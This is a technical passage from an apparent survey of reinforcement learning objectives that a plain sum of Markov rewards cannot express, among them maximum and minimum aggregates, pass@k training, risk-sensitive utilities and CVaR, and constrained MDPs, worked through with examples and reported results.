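with v(s, y) = y when the run ends. In the example, the gamble wins by 7.5 to 6 when y = 5, and the sure option wins by 6 to 5 when y = 0. With discounting, y must also be divided by γ after every step. At γ = 0.9, a best reward of 5 becomes 5.56 one step later, because a reward at that point has to be that large to match it. Veviurko and colleagues prove that learning with this rule converges to the correct values, with or without chance. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) derives the same failure for maximum costs and also repairs it by enlarging the state.

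In a simulated maze, Veviurko and colleagues placed rewards along the shortest path to a goal, with larger rewards closer to it. When the rewards were far apart, standard algorithms tended to settle for a poor policy, while versions that maximised the largest single reward still learned to reach the goal. In a maze where some moves were random, the new method succeeded, but Gottipati and colleagues' rule was very inconsistent. The new method also learned to push and slide a puck to a target with a robot arm, which the standard algorithm failed to do. In the maze, reaching the goal was the best policy whether the agent maximised the sum or the largest reward, so these results show that using a maximum can make learning easier but do not show that the task required it.

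### Where the simpler rules are exact

Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, replace the sum with other operations and give conditions under which learning finds the best policy. They focus on the minimum, which they use to maximise flow rates in networks. Their guarantee covers only deterministic environments.

The minimum works there because a better future never makes the whole run worse. If the slowest link so far has speed 5, a continuation whose slowest link has speed 4 is better than one whose slowest link has speed 3. Continuations with minimum speeds of 6 and 8 tie, so choosing the faster one does no harm. An agent can therefore choose the best continuation without knowing the past. The same is true of the maximum, so Gottipati and colleagues' rule is exact when the environment and the policy are both deterministic.

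A slow early link can still make learning difficult, because later choices then barely affect the minimum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-flow Routing in Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (2025) describes this problem in wireless routing and addresses it by dropping the immediate reward and training every choice on the bottleneck rate of the finished route.

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to aggregates that need several numbers. For an average, the agent estimates both the sum and the number of future rewards. The method changes how the rewards are combined but leaves the state and the rewards the same.

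But their theory defines an optimal policy as a single policy that is best from every state, and for an average there may be no such policy, even without chance. Suppose the first step earns 0, and the agent then chooses between one step worth 6 and ten steps worth 5 each. From the second step onward, the short option has the higher average, so a rule based only on future rewards picks it. Over the whole run, however, the short option averages 3 and the long one about 4.5. For settings with chance, Tang and colleagues show how to compute the full distribution of the aggregate for a given policy, but they leave to future work whether the rules for finding the best policy converge.

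In their simulated moon landing, an agent that maximised its minimum reward descended cautiously, while one that maximised its maximum reward fired its engines aggressively and was more likely to crash. A third agent, which maximised the sum of its rewards minus their variance, stayed in the air until the mission ended, because any landing, good or bad, brings one very large reward or penalty, which increases the variance.

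### The worst moment as a safety margin

Safety researchers often want to maximise the smallest margin during a run, such as a robot's closest distance to an obstacle. Let g(s) be the margin in state s, where a negative value means failure. In endless runs, a plain minimum rule can fail to determine a unique value. If a robot stands still with a margin of 5, the state's value must satisfy v = min(5, v), which is true for every v up to 5.

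Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, build on a discounted rule that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min( g(s), max over a of V(s′) ).

This treats the run as ending with probability 1 − γ at each step. For the robot that stands still, with γ = 0.9, the equation becomes v = 0.5 + 0.9 × min(5, v), whose only solution is v = 5.

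Rao and colleagues also include an adversary that disturbs the robot as badly as possible. But when the next state is random, their rule averages V over the possible next states. If the next state has a value of 3 or −1 with equal probability, the average is 1, so the current state can count as safe although half the runs may fail. A designer who wants a guarantee would have to treat the random outcome as chosen by the adversary.

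The agent learns the safety value and the task value together, and the safety value sets an upper limit on the task value. Once that limit applies, more reward can't make up for a small safety margin. In simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances, the trained agents almost never violated the safety requirements.

### Turning an aggregate into a sum

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, leave the Bellman equation alone and change the rewards. At each step, the agent receives the amount by which the latest reward changes f:

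new reward = f(r₀, …, r_t) − f(r₀, …, r_{t−1}).

These differences add up to f for the whole run, just as Bowling and colleagues' increases in utility add up to the utility of a history. When f is the maximum, the rewards 3, 1, 5 become 3, 0, 2, which sum to 5.

To compute the differences, the state needs a memory h. One function updates it, h_{t+1} = u(h_t, r_t), and another gives the new reward, ρ(h_t, r_t). For the maximum, h is the best reward so far, u(h, r) = max(h, r) and ρ(h, r) = max(0, r − h). The first reward simply counts in full. For the minimum, both maxima become minima. For the average, h contains the sum and the number of rewards so far, and ρ is the new average minus the old one. (The paper's formula for the average divides by one step too many.)

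| Aggregate | Memory h | New rewards for 3, 1, 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Best so far | 3, 0, 2 | 5 |
| Minimum | Worst so far | 3, −2, 0 | 1 |
| Average | Sum and count | 3, −1, 1 | 3 |
| Average ÷ standard deviation | Average, average square and count | 0, 2, −0.16 | 1.84 |

(The last row counts the ratio as 0 after one reward, when the standard deviation is still 0.)

In the molecule example, an agent with h = 5 gains 1 from the sure 6. From the gamble it gains 5 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.5, so it correctly chooses the gamble. Nägele and colleagues prove that for every policy, the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected value of f, whether or not outcomes are random. The mapping therefore preserves the ranking of policies, and any standard algorithm can use it.

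Nägele and colleagues illustrate the need for memory with an agent that maximises its expected minimum reward. Its first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The best policy is to gamble after a 1 but not after a −1, which gives an expected minimum of −0.15. Without memory, the best policy is to gamble every time, which gives −0.2. They report that Cui and Yu's method does worse, at −0.5, but this is because their calculation counts the end of the run as another reward of 0, which makes the gamble look worse than the sure 0.

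### When a small memory is enough

A memory that lists all the rewards so far always works, but it grows with every step. A memory of fixed size is enough exactly when the agent can update f from a fixed set of numbers after each reward. Nägele and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check, which is that f depends only on the number of steps and on k running totals, each of which combines one value per step using a single operation such as addition, multiplication or maximum. The agent then needs to store at most k + 1 numbers. For example, to compute the Sharpe ratio, it stores the sum of the rewards, the sum of their squares, and the number of steps.

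The median doesn't fit this pattern, because many of the earlier rewards could still become the middle one, depending on later rewards. Tang and colleagues exclude it from their method for the same reason. But if rewards can only be whole numbers from 0 to 10, eleven counters, one for each value, are enough to compute the median.

Even when h is only a few numbers, the state space can be very large, as with the counters added to reward machines, so the agent has to generalise between similar values of h.

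### Experiments with the mapping

Nägele and colleagues tested the mapping on several kinds of task. In a moon landing with random wind, they penalised agents for the spacecraft's maximum speed. These agents consistently balanced landing well and limiting maximum speed better than agents penalised at every step for the square of their speed.

Other tasks involved searching for the lowest-cost version of an object, such as a diagram of a quantum process. The agent made a series of changes, and only the lowest cost it reached counted. If the cost goes from 10 to 12 and then to 7, ordinary rewards for cost reductions are −2 and 5, while the mapping gives 0 and 3. The agent therefore isn't penalized for a temporary increase that leads to a lower cost. On the quantum diagrams, an agent with ordinary rewards needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance.

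Nägele and colleagues measured average performance over all of training on ten problems in quantum error correction. The mapping improved this average by 3% to 62% in the five problems that involved preparing quantum states, but made almost no difference in the five that involved finding new codes. They also found that learning started slowly when runs lasted many hundreds of steps, possibly because an agent that mostly raises the cost at first earns almost no rewards.

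The mapping also lets an agent maximise the Sharpe ratio exactly, whereas earlier methods used a step-by-step approximation. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to divide money among 11 sectors of the US stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. In the training years, the exact method reached a ratio of 13.33 and the approximation 10.51. In later test years, the exact method reached 0.51 and the approximation 0.53, so the agents had mostly learned patterns specific to the training data.

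Tang and colleagues later compared the methods in the same trading environment and reported a test ratio of 1.12 for their own method, 0.48 for the mapping and 0.29 for the approximation. But the standard deviations across five training runs were between 0.79 and 1.22, so this is weak evidence that their method is better.

### Success in k attempts

Developers of language models often let a model answer the same mathematics or programming problem several times, and count the problem as solved if at least one answer is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of solving the problem in k attempts is

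pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

This takes the maximum over several runs instead of within one. For a single problem, it ranks models in the same order as p does. Over several problems, the order can change. Suppose one model solves the first of two problems 90% of the time and never solves the second, while another model solves each 40% of the time:

| Success rates | Average pass@1 | Average pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
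| 0.9 and 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

The first model is better with one attempt, but the second is much better with four. Further improvement on the first problem would hardly help the first model, because it already solves that problem almost every time in four attempts.

An ordinary reward for each answer can't reproduce this objective in general. Suppose a model can't tell two questions apart, and the right answer is A for one and B for the other. If it always answers A, or always answers B, its average pass@2 is 0.5. If it tosses a coin for every attempt, its average pass@2 is 0.75. An ordinary reward would score coin-tossing midway between always answering A and always answering B, so it can't rank coin-tossing above both.

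Treating both attempts as one long run, with a reward for the first success, makes the objective a sum again. But the attempts must be independent, so the model can't use its first answer to choose its second. If it could, it would answer A and then B, and always succeed. Randomness helps here because the reward depends on the earlier attempt but the policy isn't allowed to.

### Training for several attempts

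Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show how to train a model on this objective directly. The model gives n answers to a problem, of which c are correct. An unbiased estimate of pass@k is the probability that a random group of k of these answers contains a correct one:

ρ(n, c, k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 8 answers, 2 of them correct, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79.

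Training then adjusts the probability of each answer according to its weight. A correct answer gets a weight of k/n, and an incorrect one gets (k/n) · ρ(n − 1, c, k − 1), because it may be in a group with a correct answer. The gap between the two weights determines how strongly training favors correct answers. With 8 answers and k = 4, the gap is 0.29 if one answer is correct, 0.14 if two are, and 0 if six are. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. Walder and Karkhanis give a similar method for numerical scores, where the objective, max@k, is the expected best score among k answers.

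They trained two open models, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and tested them on mathematics problems:

| Model | Trained for | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | k = 1 | 22.2% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 | k = 8 | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | k = 1 | 51.2% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | k = 8 | 48.6% | 59.0% | 61.9% |

Training for eight attempts raised pass@16 by 5 to 6 percentage points and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 3. Walder and Karkhanis often avoided this trade-off by changing k during training, which gave strong results on both measures. On difficult problem sets where ordinary training stalled, the model kept improving when trained with a larger k, probably because it explored more.

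*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how training for pass@k can lower pass@1. A small increase in a problem's success rate p raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. At k = 4, this factor is 2.9 for a problem with a 10% success rate but only 0.004 for one with a 90% success rate. Because the same model answers both, a change that helps with the hard problem may make the easy one less reliable, and training for pass@4 gives that decline almost no weight.

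*POPE* (2026) tries pass@k training as a remedy for the opposite problem, in which training for pass@1 improves results on some questions while making correct answers to others rarer. But a larger k can't help when every sampled answer to a question fails, because all the weights are then 0. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) aims to stabilize max@k training with a new estimator that adjusts the weights to average zero.

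## Risk and other goals about the distribution of returns

A designer may want to add up the rewards in each run but not judge a policy by its average total. Skalse and Abate compare a certain return of 5 with a gamble that returns 11 or 0 with equal probability. Many people would take the 5, but J ranks the gamble higher because its average return is 5.5.

One way to express this caution is to apply a utility function f to each run's return G and maximise the expected value of f(G). If f is the square root, the sure 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble only 1.66. Another way is to judge the whole distribution of returns, for example by its variance or its worst outcomes. In both cases, the best action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected.

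### A penalty on variance

Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever it does. It then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer wants to maximise the mean undiscounted return minus κ times its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

| Second reward | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score at κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
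| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Always 1" scores 1.5 − 0.25κ, while choosing the opposite of the first reward scores 1 for any κ, so the opposite is best when κ is above 2. An agent that can't remember the first reward can't follow this policy, and tossing a coin for the second reward only adds variance. So no Markov reward expresses the goal if the state omits the first reward.

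The best policy is also rather strange, because the agent turns down a free reward of 1 after a first reward of 1. "Always 1" never gives a lower return than this policy and gives a higher one half the time, but it is not optimal because variance penalises unexpectedly good returns as much as unexpectedly bad ones. This is a good reason to prefer an increasing utility function, or a measure based only on bad outcomes.

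### Why a Markov reward can't curve the return

Economists usually model caution with a concave utility function f, which rises more and more slowly. Common choices are exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic functions. A designer might hope to find a second Markov reward whose return equals f(G), where G is the original return, so that an ordinary learning algorithm would learn a cautious policy.

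No such reward exists for any of these functions if every sequence of states and actions is possible. Under a Markov reward, changing the first step changes the return by the same amount whatever comes later. With a square-root utility, raising the first reward from 0 to 1 raises the utility from 0 to 1 if the later steps add nothing to the return, but only from 3 to about 3.16 if they add 9.

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result, their Theorem 2. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same way, their returns satisfy

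G₁ = b·G₂ + a,

where a and b are constants and b is positive. A designer can therefore change the unit and the zero point of the return but nothing else. Their corollaries rule out the four kinds of utility function above.

The 0.5 comes from the following argument. The two rewards must agree on which state–action pairs are worst and best, because they rank endless repetitions of each pair the same way. After rescaling, the worst pair earns 0 and the best earns 1 under both rewards. If γ is at least 0.5, runs of 0s and 1s can produce every return between 0 and 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.5, for example, a pair that earns 0.625, followed by 0s forever, ties with a run that earns 1 at steps 1 and 3 (counting from 0) and 0 otherwise, since 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. The other reward must reproduce this tie, so it must also give that pair 0.625. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so the rescaled rewards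 are identical.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs a condition on γ, but it does need some lower limit. Suppose γ = 0.1 and three actions earn 0, 0.5 and 1 under one reward and 0, 0.4 and 1 under another. All later rewards together are worth at most about 0.11, so the first step at which two runs differ always decides which is better. The two rewards therefore rank all runs alike, but neither return is a rescaling of the other. The corollaries don't depend on this limit, because the square-root argument works for any strictly concave function and any γ between 0 and 1.

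The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that a given environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state and the rewards stop at the end of each branch. Each state is then in effect augmented with its entire history, so a Markov reward can turn the original return into any function of that return. Skalse and Abate object that designing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the same reward would lead to different behaviour in other environments.

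### Exponential utility needs no memory

Exponential utility, 1 − e^(−βG), is a special case. The larger β is, the more the agent avoids risk. If the agent has already collected c and will collect G more, then without discounting

e^(−β(c+G)) = e^(−βc) · e^(−βG).

The past reward multiplies the score of every option by the same positive number, so it can't change which option is best. To maximise the expected utility, the agent minimises W, the expected value of e^(−βG), which has its own Bellman equation:

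W(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) · e^(−β·R(s,a,s′)) · W(s′), summing over s′,

with W = 1 at the end of the run. The reward multiplies the future value here instead of being added to it. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, credit this method to Howard and Matheson (1972). If returns follow a normal distribution, exponential utility ranks policies by their mean minus β/2 times their variance. (The paper's formula omits the 1/2.) But unlike a variance penalty, it never leads an agent to turn down free reward.

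Marthe and colleagues prove that for undiscounted runs of fixed length, the mean and exponential utility are essentially the only continuous goals that an agent can always optimise exactly by working backwards on the original states. This holds even for distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent tracks the whole distribution of future returns.

The proof shows that such a goal must meet two conditions. First, it must satisfy the independence axiom, which for a continuous goal means that it is an expected utility. Second, adding the same amount to every outcome must never reverse a preference, and only linear and exponential utility functions meet this condition. The square root fails the second condition. An agent with square-root utility that has collected nothing so far prefers the sure 5 to the gamble between 11 and 0, but one that has already collected 100 prefers the gamble,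 which has an expected utility of 10.27, compared with 10.25 for the sure 5.

With discounting, the agent also needs a clock in the exponential case, because rewards from step t onwards are scaled by γ^t and it has to replace β with β·γ^t. This coefficient shrinks over time, so the agent gradually becomes risk-neutral. Moghimi and colleagues prove a bound on how much an agent loses by switching to a risk-neutral policy after T steps. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it loses less than 0.001 by switching after 50 steps.

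### The worst outcomes and the stock

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction τ of runs. At τ = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and lower values of τ make the agent more cautious.

Suppose the agent first receives 0 or 4 with equal probability. It then chooses between a sure 2 and a gamble that gives 6 or 0 with equal probability. There is no discounting, and τ is 0.5, so only the worse half of the runs counts:

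| After a 0 | After a 4 | Equally likely returns | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 2 | Sure 2 | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 4, 6, 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Sure 2 | Gamble | 2, 2, 4, 10 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Gamble | Sure 2 | 0, 6, 6, 6 | 4.5 | 3 |

The best policy gambles when the agent is behind and plays safe when it is ahead. The agent must commit to this policy, because if it recalculated the CVaR after a first reward of 0, it would compare a sure 2 with a gamble whose worse half is 0, and take the sure 2.

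Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues describe a solution in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, which builds on work by Bäuerle and Ott (2011). It uses a different formula for CVaR, in which b is a target return:

CVaR = max over b of [ b − E[max(b − G, 0)]/τ ].

For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall below b. The designer can solve this problem for each b and then choose the b that gives the highest value.

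To minimise the shortfall, the agent needs to know how far it still is from the target. Bäuerle and Ott therefore add a number c, the stock, to the state. It starts at −b, and after each reward r it becomes

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

In the example, the best target is 6, so the stock starts at −6. After a reward of 0, the stock is still −6. The sure 2 then leaves a shortfall of 4, while the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 3. After a reward of 4, the stock is −2. The sure 2 then leaves no shortfall, while the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 1.

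Dividing by γ keeps the stock in the same units as future rewards. With γ = 0.9 and a target of 5, a first reward of 1 changes the stock from −5 to −4.44, because the remaining rewards, discounted from the next step, must now total 4.44. In general, if G_t is the return from step t onwards,

c_0 + G_0 = γ^t · (c_t + G_t).

The stock and the future return therefore determine the final outcome at every step, up to a known factor.

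### Distributional dynamic programming

Ávila Pires and colleagues extend this method to many other goals. For each pair of state and stock, the agent stores the whole distribution of its future return instead of a single value. Each round of the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each action, combine the possible next rewards with the stored distributions for the states and stocks they lead to.
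2. Add the current stock, and score the resulting distribution of c + G by the designer's goal.
3. Keep the distribution for the action with the highest score.

The goal must meet two conditions. First, if one option is at least as good as another in every possible case, it must also be at least as good before the case is known. Second, multiplying all outcomes by γ must not reverse a preference. If either condition fails, there is an environment in which choosing the best-scoring action at each step gives a suboptimal policy. For endless discounted runs, the guarantees also require that small changes in the returns cause only proportionately small changes in the score.

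Every expected utility meets the condition on chance, but many fail the others:

| Goal | Utility of x = c + G | Guarantee for runs of bounded length | Guarantee for endless discounted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | x | Yes | Yes |
| Small shortfall below a target | min(x, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Small distance from a target | −\|x\| | Yes | Yes |
| Small squared distance from a target | −x² | Yes | No |
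| High probability of beating a target | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | Yes | No |
| High probability of beating a target by a margin m | 1 if x > m, otherwise 0 | Only without discounting | No |

In endless runs, an agent that maximizes its probability of beating a target can keep putting off a reward. Suppose the target is 0 and the agent can take a reward of 1 at any time. Waiting one more step shrinks the reward but leaves it above 0. Waiting therefore never looks worse than taking the reward now, but an agent that always waits never gets the reward.

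The stock can also handle the variance penalty when there is no discounting, because the variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number b. The agent maximises the expected value of G − κ(G − b)² for each b, and the designer picks the b that gives the highest maximum. In the earlier example, with κ = 3 and b = 1, an agent that has received 0 chooses 1, because that gives a utility of 1 and choosing 0 gives −3. An agent that has received 1 chooses 0, because that gives a utility of 1 and choosing 1 gives −1.

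Many of these goals don't require whole distributions. If f(γx) = α·f(x) + (1−α)·f(0) for some α, then Ávila Pires and colleagues show that an ordinary agent with discount factor α can maximise the reward

α·f(c′) − f(c) + (1−α)·f(0),

subject to the same kinds of conditions as above. This is a Markov reward on pairs of state and stock. For the distance from a target without discounting, α is 1, and the reward is simply how much closer the latest step brings the agent to its target.

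Only expected utilities allow such a translation. Distributional dynamic programming can optimise a few other goals in undiscounted runs of bounded length, such as avoiding any chance of a negative return. For endless discounted runs, though, its guarantees cover only expected utilities. In theory, then, the stock accounts for much more of the gain than the distributions do.

### Targets, limits and homeostasis

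A target return suits tasks where more reward isn't always better. Suppose each apple earns a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and the agent tries to bring its stock as close to zero as possible. It will collect three apples if its stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. A designer can therefore change the task by changing the starting stock, without training a new agent.

To keep the return from falling below a limit, the designer can penalise only the amount by which it falls short. If this shortfall averages 0, the return is at or above the limit with probability 1. A constraint on the expected return is weaker, because high returns in some runs can offset returns below the limit in others.

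The stock can also be a list of numbers, each with its own target. Ávila Pires and colleagues use this to model homeostasis, an animal's tendency to keep quantities such as its energy level near a set point. Penalising the distance from the set point makes an overfed animal try to become hungrier, whereas penalising only a deficit does not. The general formula above gives the same reward that Keramati and Gutkin designed for this problem in 2011.

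In a search for new algorithms or proofs, failures do little harm and one excellent result is very valuable. For such cases, the paper also shows how to maximise the average return over the best fraction τ of runs.

### Experiments on grids and in Pong

To test these ideas, Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN, a neural-network agent that takes the stock as an extra input. On a small grid with a reward of 2 in one cell and −1 in another, a single trained agent was given eight target returns between −8 and 7, and its average return came within 0.15 of each. On another grid, with γ = 0.5, DηN learned to delay collecting a reward until discounting had reduced it to the target.

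The agent was less reliable when it had to gather a minimum return as quickly as possible. With a minimum of 1, the best policy needs at most 8 steps, but DηN took 11.6 on average. Small errors in the estimated returns probably made it too cautious, since it took even longer when the penalty for falling short was larger.

In a test of risk-seeking behaviour, the riskiest path gave the maximum return of about 4.5 with probability 1/8 and nothing with probability 1/8. The most risk-seeking agents reached the maximum in about 1/8 of runs but ended with nothing in only about 3%. Once an agent could no longer reach its very high target, every action scored 0, so it moved at random, which usually took it to a sure reward. The paper credits the result to the agent adapting to bad luck, which overstates what the agent did.

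The hardest test was the video game Pong, in which each point won earns 1 and each point lost earns −1. The same agent had to reach different scores on request, which sometimes meant losing points on purpose:

| Requested return | Average return | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
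| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent came close to every target except 4, perhaps because it saw too few examples of such high returns in training. The researchers also replayed each recorded sequence with a different starting stock, a technique much like counterfactual experience for reward machines, and couldn't reproduce the results without it.

They also cut the games from thirty minutes to 25 seconds. With γ = 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point after 25 seconds changes the return by only 0.32, and a point after a minute changes it by 0.07, so late in a long game the agent could hardly affect whether it hit its target.

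### Adding a clock, and what remains out of reach

Moghimi and colleagues remove the condition about multiplying outcomes by γ. They add both the stock and the time to the state, so the agent can convert c + G back into its value at the start. For runs of known, bounded length, this covers exponential utility with discounting, and any discount function that never increases.

Their method also covers a version of the variance penalty whose utility function levels off instead of eventually falling. This version agrees with the plain penalty only if no return exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2κ). In the example with κ = 3, the new version scores "always 1" at 1.08 and "opposite of the first" at 1, so the agent no longer turns down free reward.

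Attitudes to time and risk can interact in surprising ways. In one of their examples, an agent must choose one of six exits, and exit n takes 2n moves to reach. Each exit has either a sure payoff or two equally likely ones:

| Agent | Best exit with γ = 0.8 | Best exit with hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Exit 2 (70 or 0) | Exit 1 (40 or 0) |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.5 | Exit 3 (40 or 10) | Exit 5 (70 or 20) |
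| Exponential utility, β = 1.5 | Exit 4 (sure 20) | Exit 6 (40 or 30) |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer exit and the cautious agents choose more distant ones. It discounts payoffs more than exponential discounting does over short delays but less over long ones, so a safer but distant payoff keeps more of its value.

Distributional dynamic programming can't optimise every goal, even with a stock and a clock. Suppose a designer wants returns of 0 and 1 to be equally common. A policy that always returns 0 and one that always returns 1 are equally bad, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss meets the goal exactly. This preference violates the condition on chance, so the method can't optimise the goal directly, for the same reason that no reward can rank the coin-flipping vacuum above both of the policies it mixes. CVaR and variance avoid the problem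 only because choosing one number at the start turns each into an expected utility.

Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that methods that adjust a policy's action probabilities directly may suit such goals better, since the best policy may have to be random. *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) takes this approach, using policy gradients to bring the distribution of accumulated reward closer to one the designer chooses.

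## Constraints, several rewards and goals about which states are visited

A company may want its taxis to be quick, safe and cheap to run, or its security robot to visit every room about equally often. Although only the first goal needs several rewards and the second needs none, the designer can score a policy for either goal by a function F of its visit counts m. The standard objective J is the special case where F is a weighted sum of those counts. If F is curved, a mixture of two policies can score higher than either one, which cannot happen with any Markov reward.

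### When several rewards reduce to one

Suppose an agent has k Markov rewards R₁, …, R_k with expected returns J₁, …, J_k, and a rule ranks policies using only these returns. All the rewards share one discount factor, so the conflict between time preferences that Pitis studied doesn't arise. Scalarisation means replacing the rewards with a single reward that gives the same ranking.

Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces the rule's ranking of all stationary policies, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k does too (their Theorem 1). In outline, two policies with the same J₁, …, J_k tie under the rule, so they must also have the same J under the single reward. Any change in the visit counts that leaves every Jᵢ the same must therefore leave J the same. J and the Jᵢ are linear functions of the counts, and a linear function that stays constant whenever k others do is a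 weighted sum of those k, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

Harsanyi's theorem, which Pitis used to combine objectives, also derives a weighted sum from shared indifference. Skalse and Abate's result doesn't follow directly from it, because the theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and covers every lottery over them. An environment can have infinitely many possible trajectories, and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

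Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules, and find that a single reward can express each of them only in special cases:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By J₁, with ties broken by J₂, and so on | All rewards that affect the ranking order policies in the same way or in exactly opposite ways |
| Maximin | By the lowest of J₁, …, J_k | One reward always has the lowest return |
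| Threshold-counting | By how many of the returns reach their thresholds | No threshold separates any two policies |
| Constrained | By J₁ until it reaches a threshold, then by J₂ | Both rewards rank policies alike, or the threshold makes no difference |

(The exception for maximin is slightly too narrow. If R₂ is twice R₁ and returns can be positive or negative, neither reward always has the lowest return, but R₁ alone gives the right ranking.)

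Threshold-counting fails because J changes gradually as a policy's action probabilities change, while the number of thresholds reached jumps. The lexicographic rule fails less obviously. Suppose a problem has one state and three actions. Action A earns 1 on R₁, action C earns 1 on R₂, and action B earns nothing. A designer might try to rank A first by giving R₁ a large weight w and R₂ a weight of 1.

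This works for the three deterministic policies with any w above 1. In any finite environment, a large enough weight reproduces the lexicographic ranking of deterministic policies, because there are finitely many of them. But the rule must also rank a policy that chooses A with a small probability p and B otherwise. This policy has a higher J₁ than always choosing C, so it should rank higher. The weighted sum ranks it lower whenever p is below 1/w, so no weight is large enough for every p.

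### Maximin needs randomness, not memory

Now suppose there are only two actions. A earns 1 on R₁ and B earns 1 on R₂. With γ = 0.9, the policies score as follows:

| Policy | J₁ | J₂ | Lowest | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10w₁ |
| Always B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10w₂ |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5w₁ + 5w₂ |

The coin-tossing policy is best under maximin, because J₁ and J₂ always total 10. Its weighted sum is halfway between those of "always A" and "always B", so it can be optimal only if w₁ = w₂. But then those two policies are optimal as well, although maximin ranks them last.

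Under the maximin rule as Skalse and Abate define it, the best policy never has to be non-stationary. The rule depends only on expected returns, which depend only on visit counts, and by Laroche and colleagues' theorem, any policy with memory has the same visit counts as some stationary policy. Skalse and Abate are therefore wrong to suggest that it might have to be, on the grounds that the right action could depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. Maximin does, however, remove the guarantee that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

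### Constrained decision processes

Designers often care most about one reward and want the others only to be good enough. A government in an epidemic might try to keep the economy going while limiting infections, to take an example from Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. A constrained MDP has a main reward R₀ and further rewards with thresholds θᵢ, and the agent must

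maximise J₀ subject to Jᵢ ≥ θᵢ for every i.

Suppose the robot vacuum from the first section must spend at least 5.5 discounted steps at its dock. Never leaving gives 10 such steps and a J₀ of 5, while leaving at once gives 1 step and a J₀ of 7. Its best option is to choose between these two plans with a fair coin toss, which gives exactly 5.5 steps on average and a J₀ of 6.

Each constraint makes a flat cut through the solid of achievable visit counts and removes the part on one side. The best remaining point may be a new corner created by the cut, and such a corner corresponds to a random policy. The problem is still a linear program, so a computer can solve it efficiently when the environment is known. Szepesvári also notes that with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states.

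Some designers can't accept even that, because a company may struggle to explain why a dice roll decided what a customer saw or how a car behaved. But ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder, since deciding whether any stationary deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a round trip can visit each of N cities exactly once. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home city, and the thresholds require a return of exactly 1/(1 − γ^N). A stationary deterministic policy achieves this only if it comes home every N steps. It can't repeat any other city on the way, because it would then loop forever without getting home, so it must visit every city exactly once.

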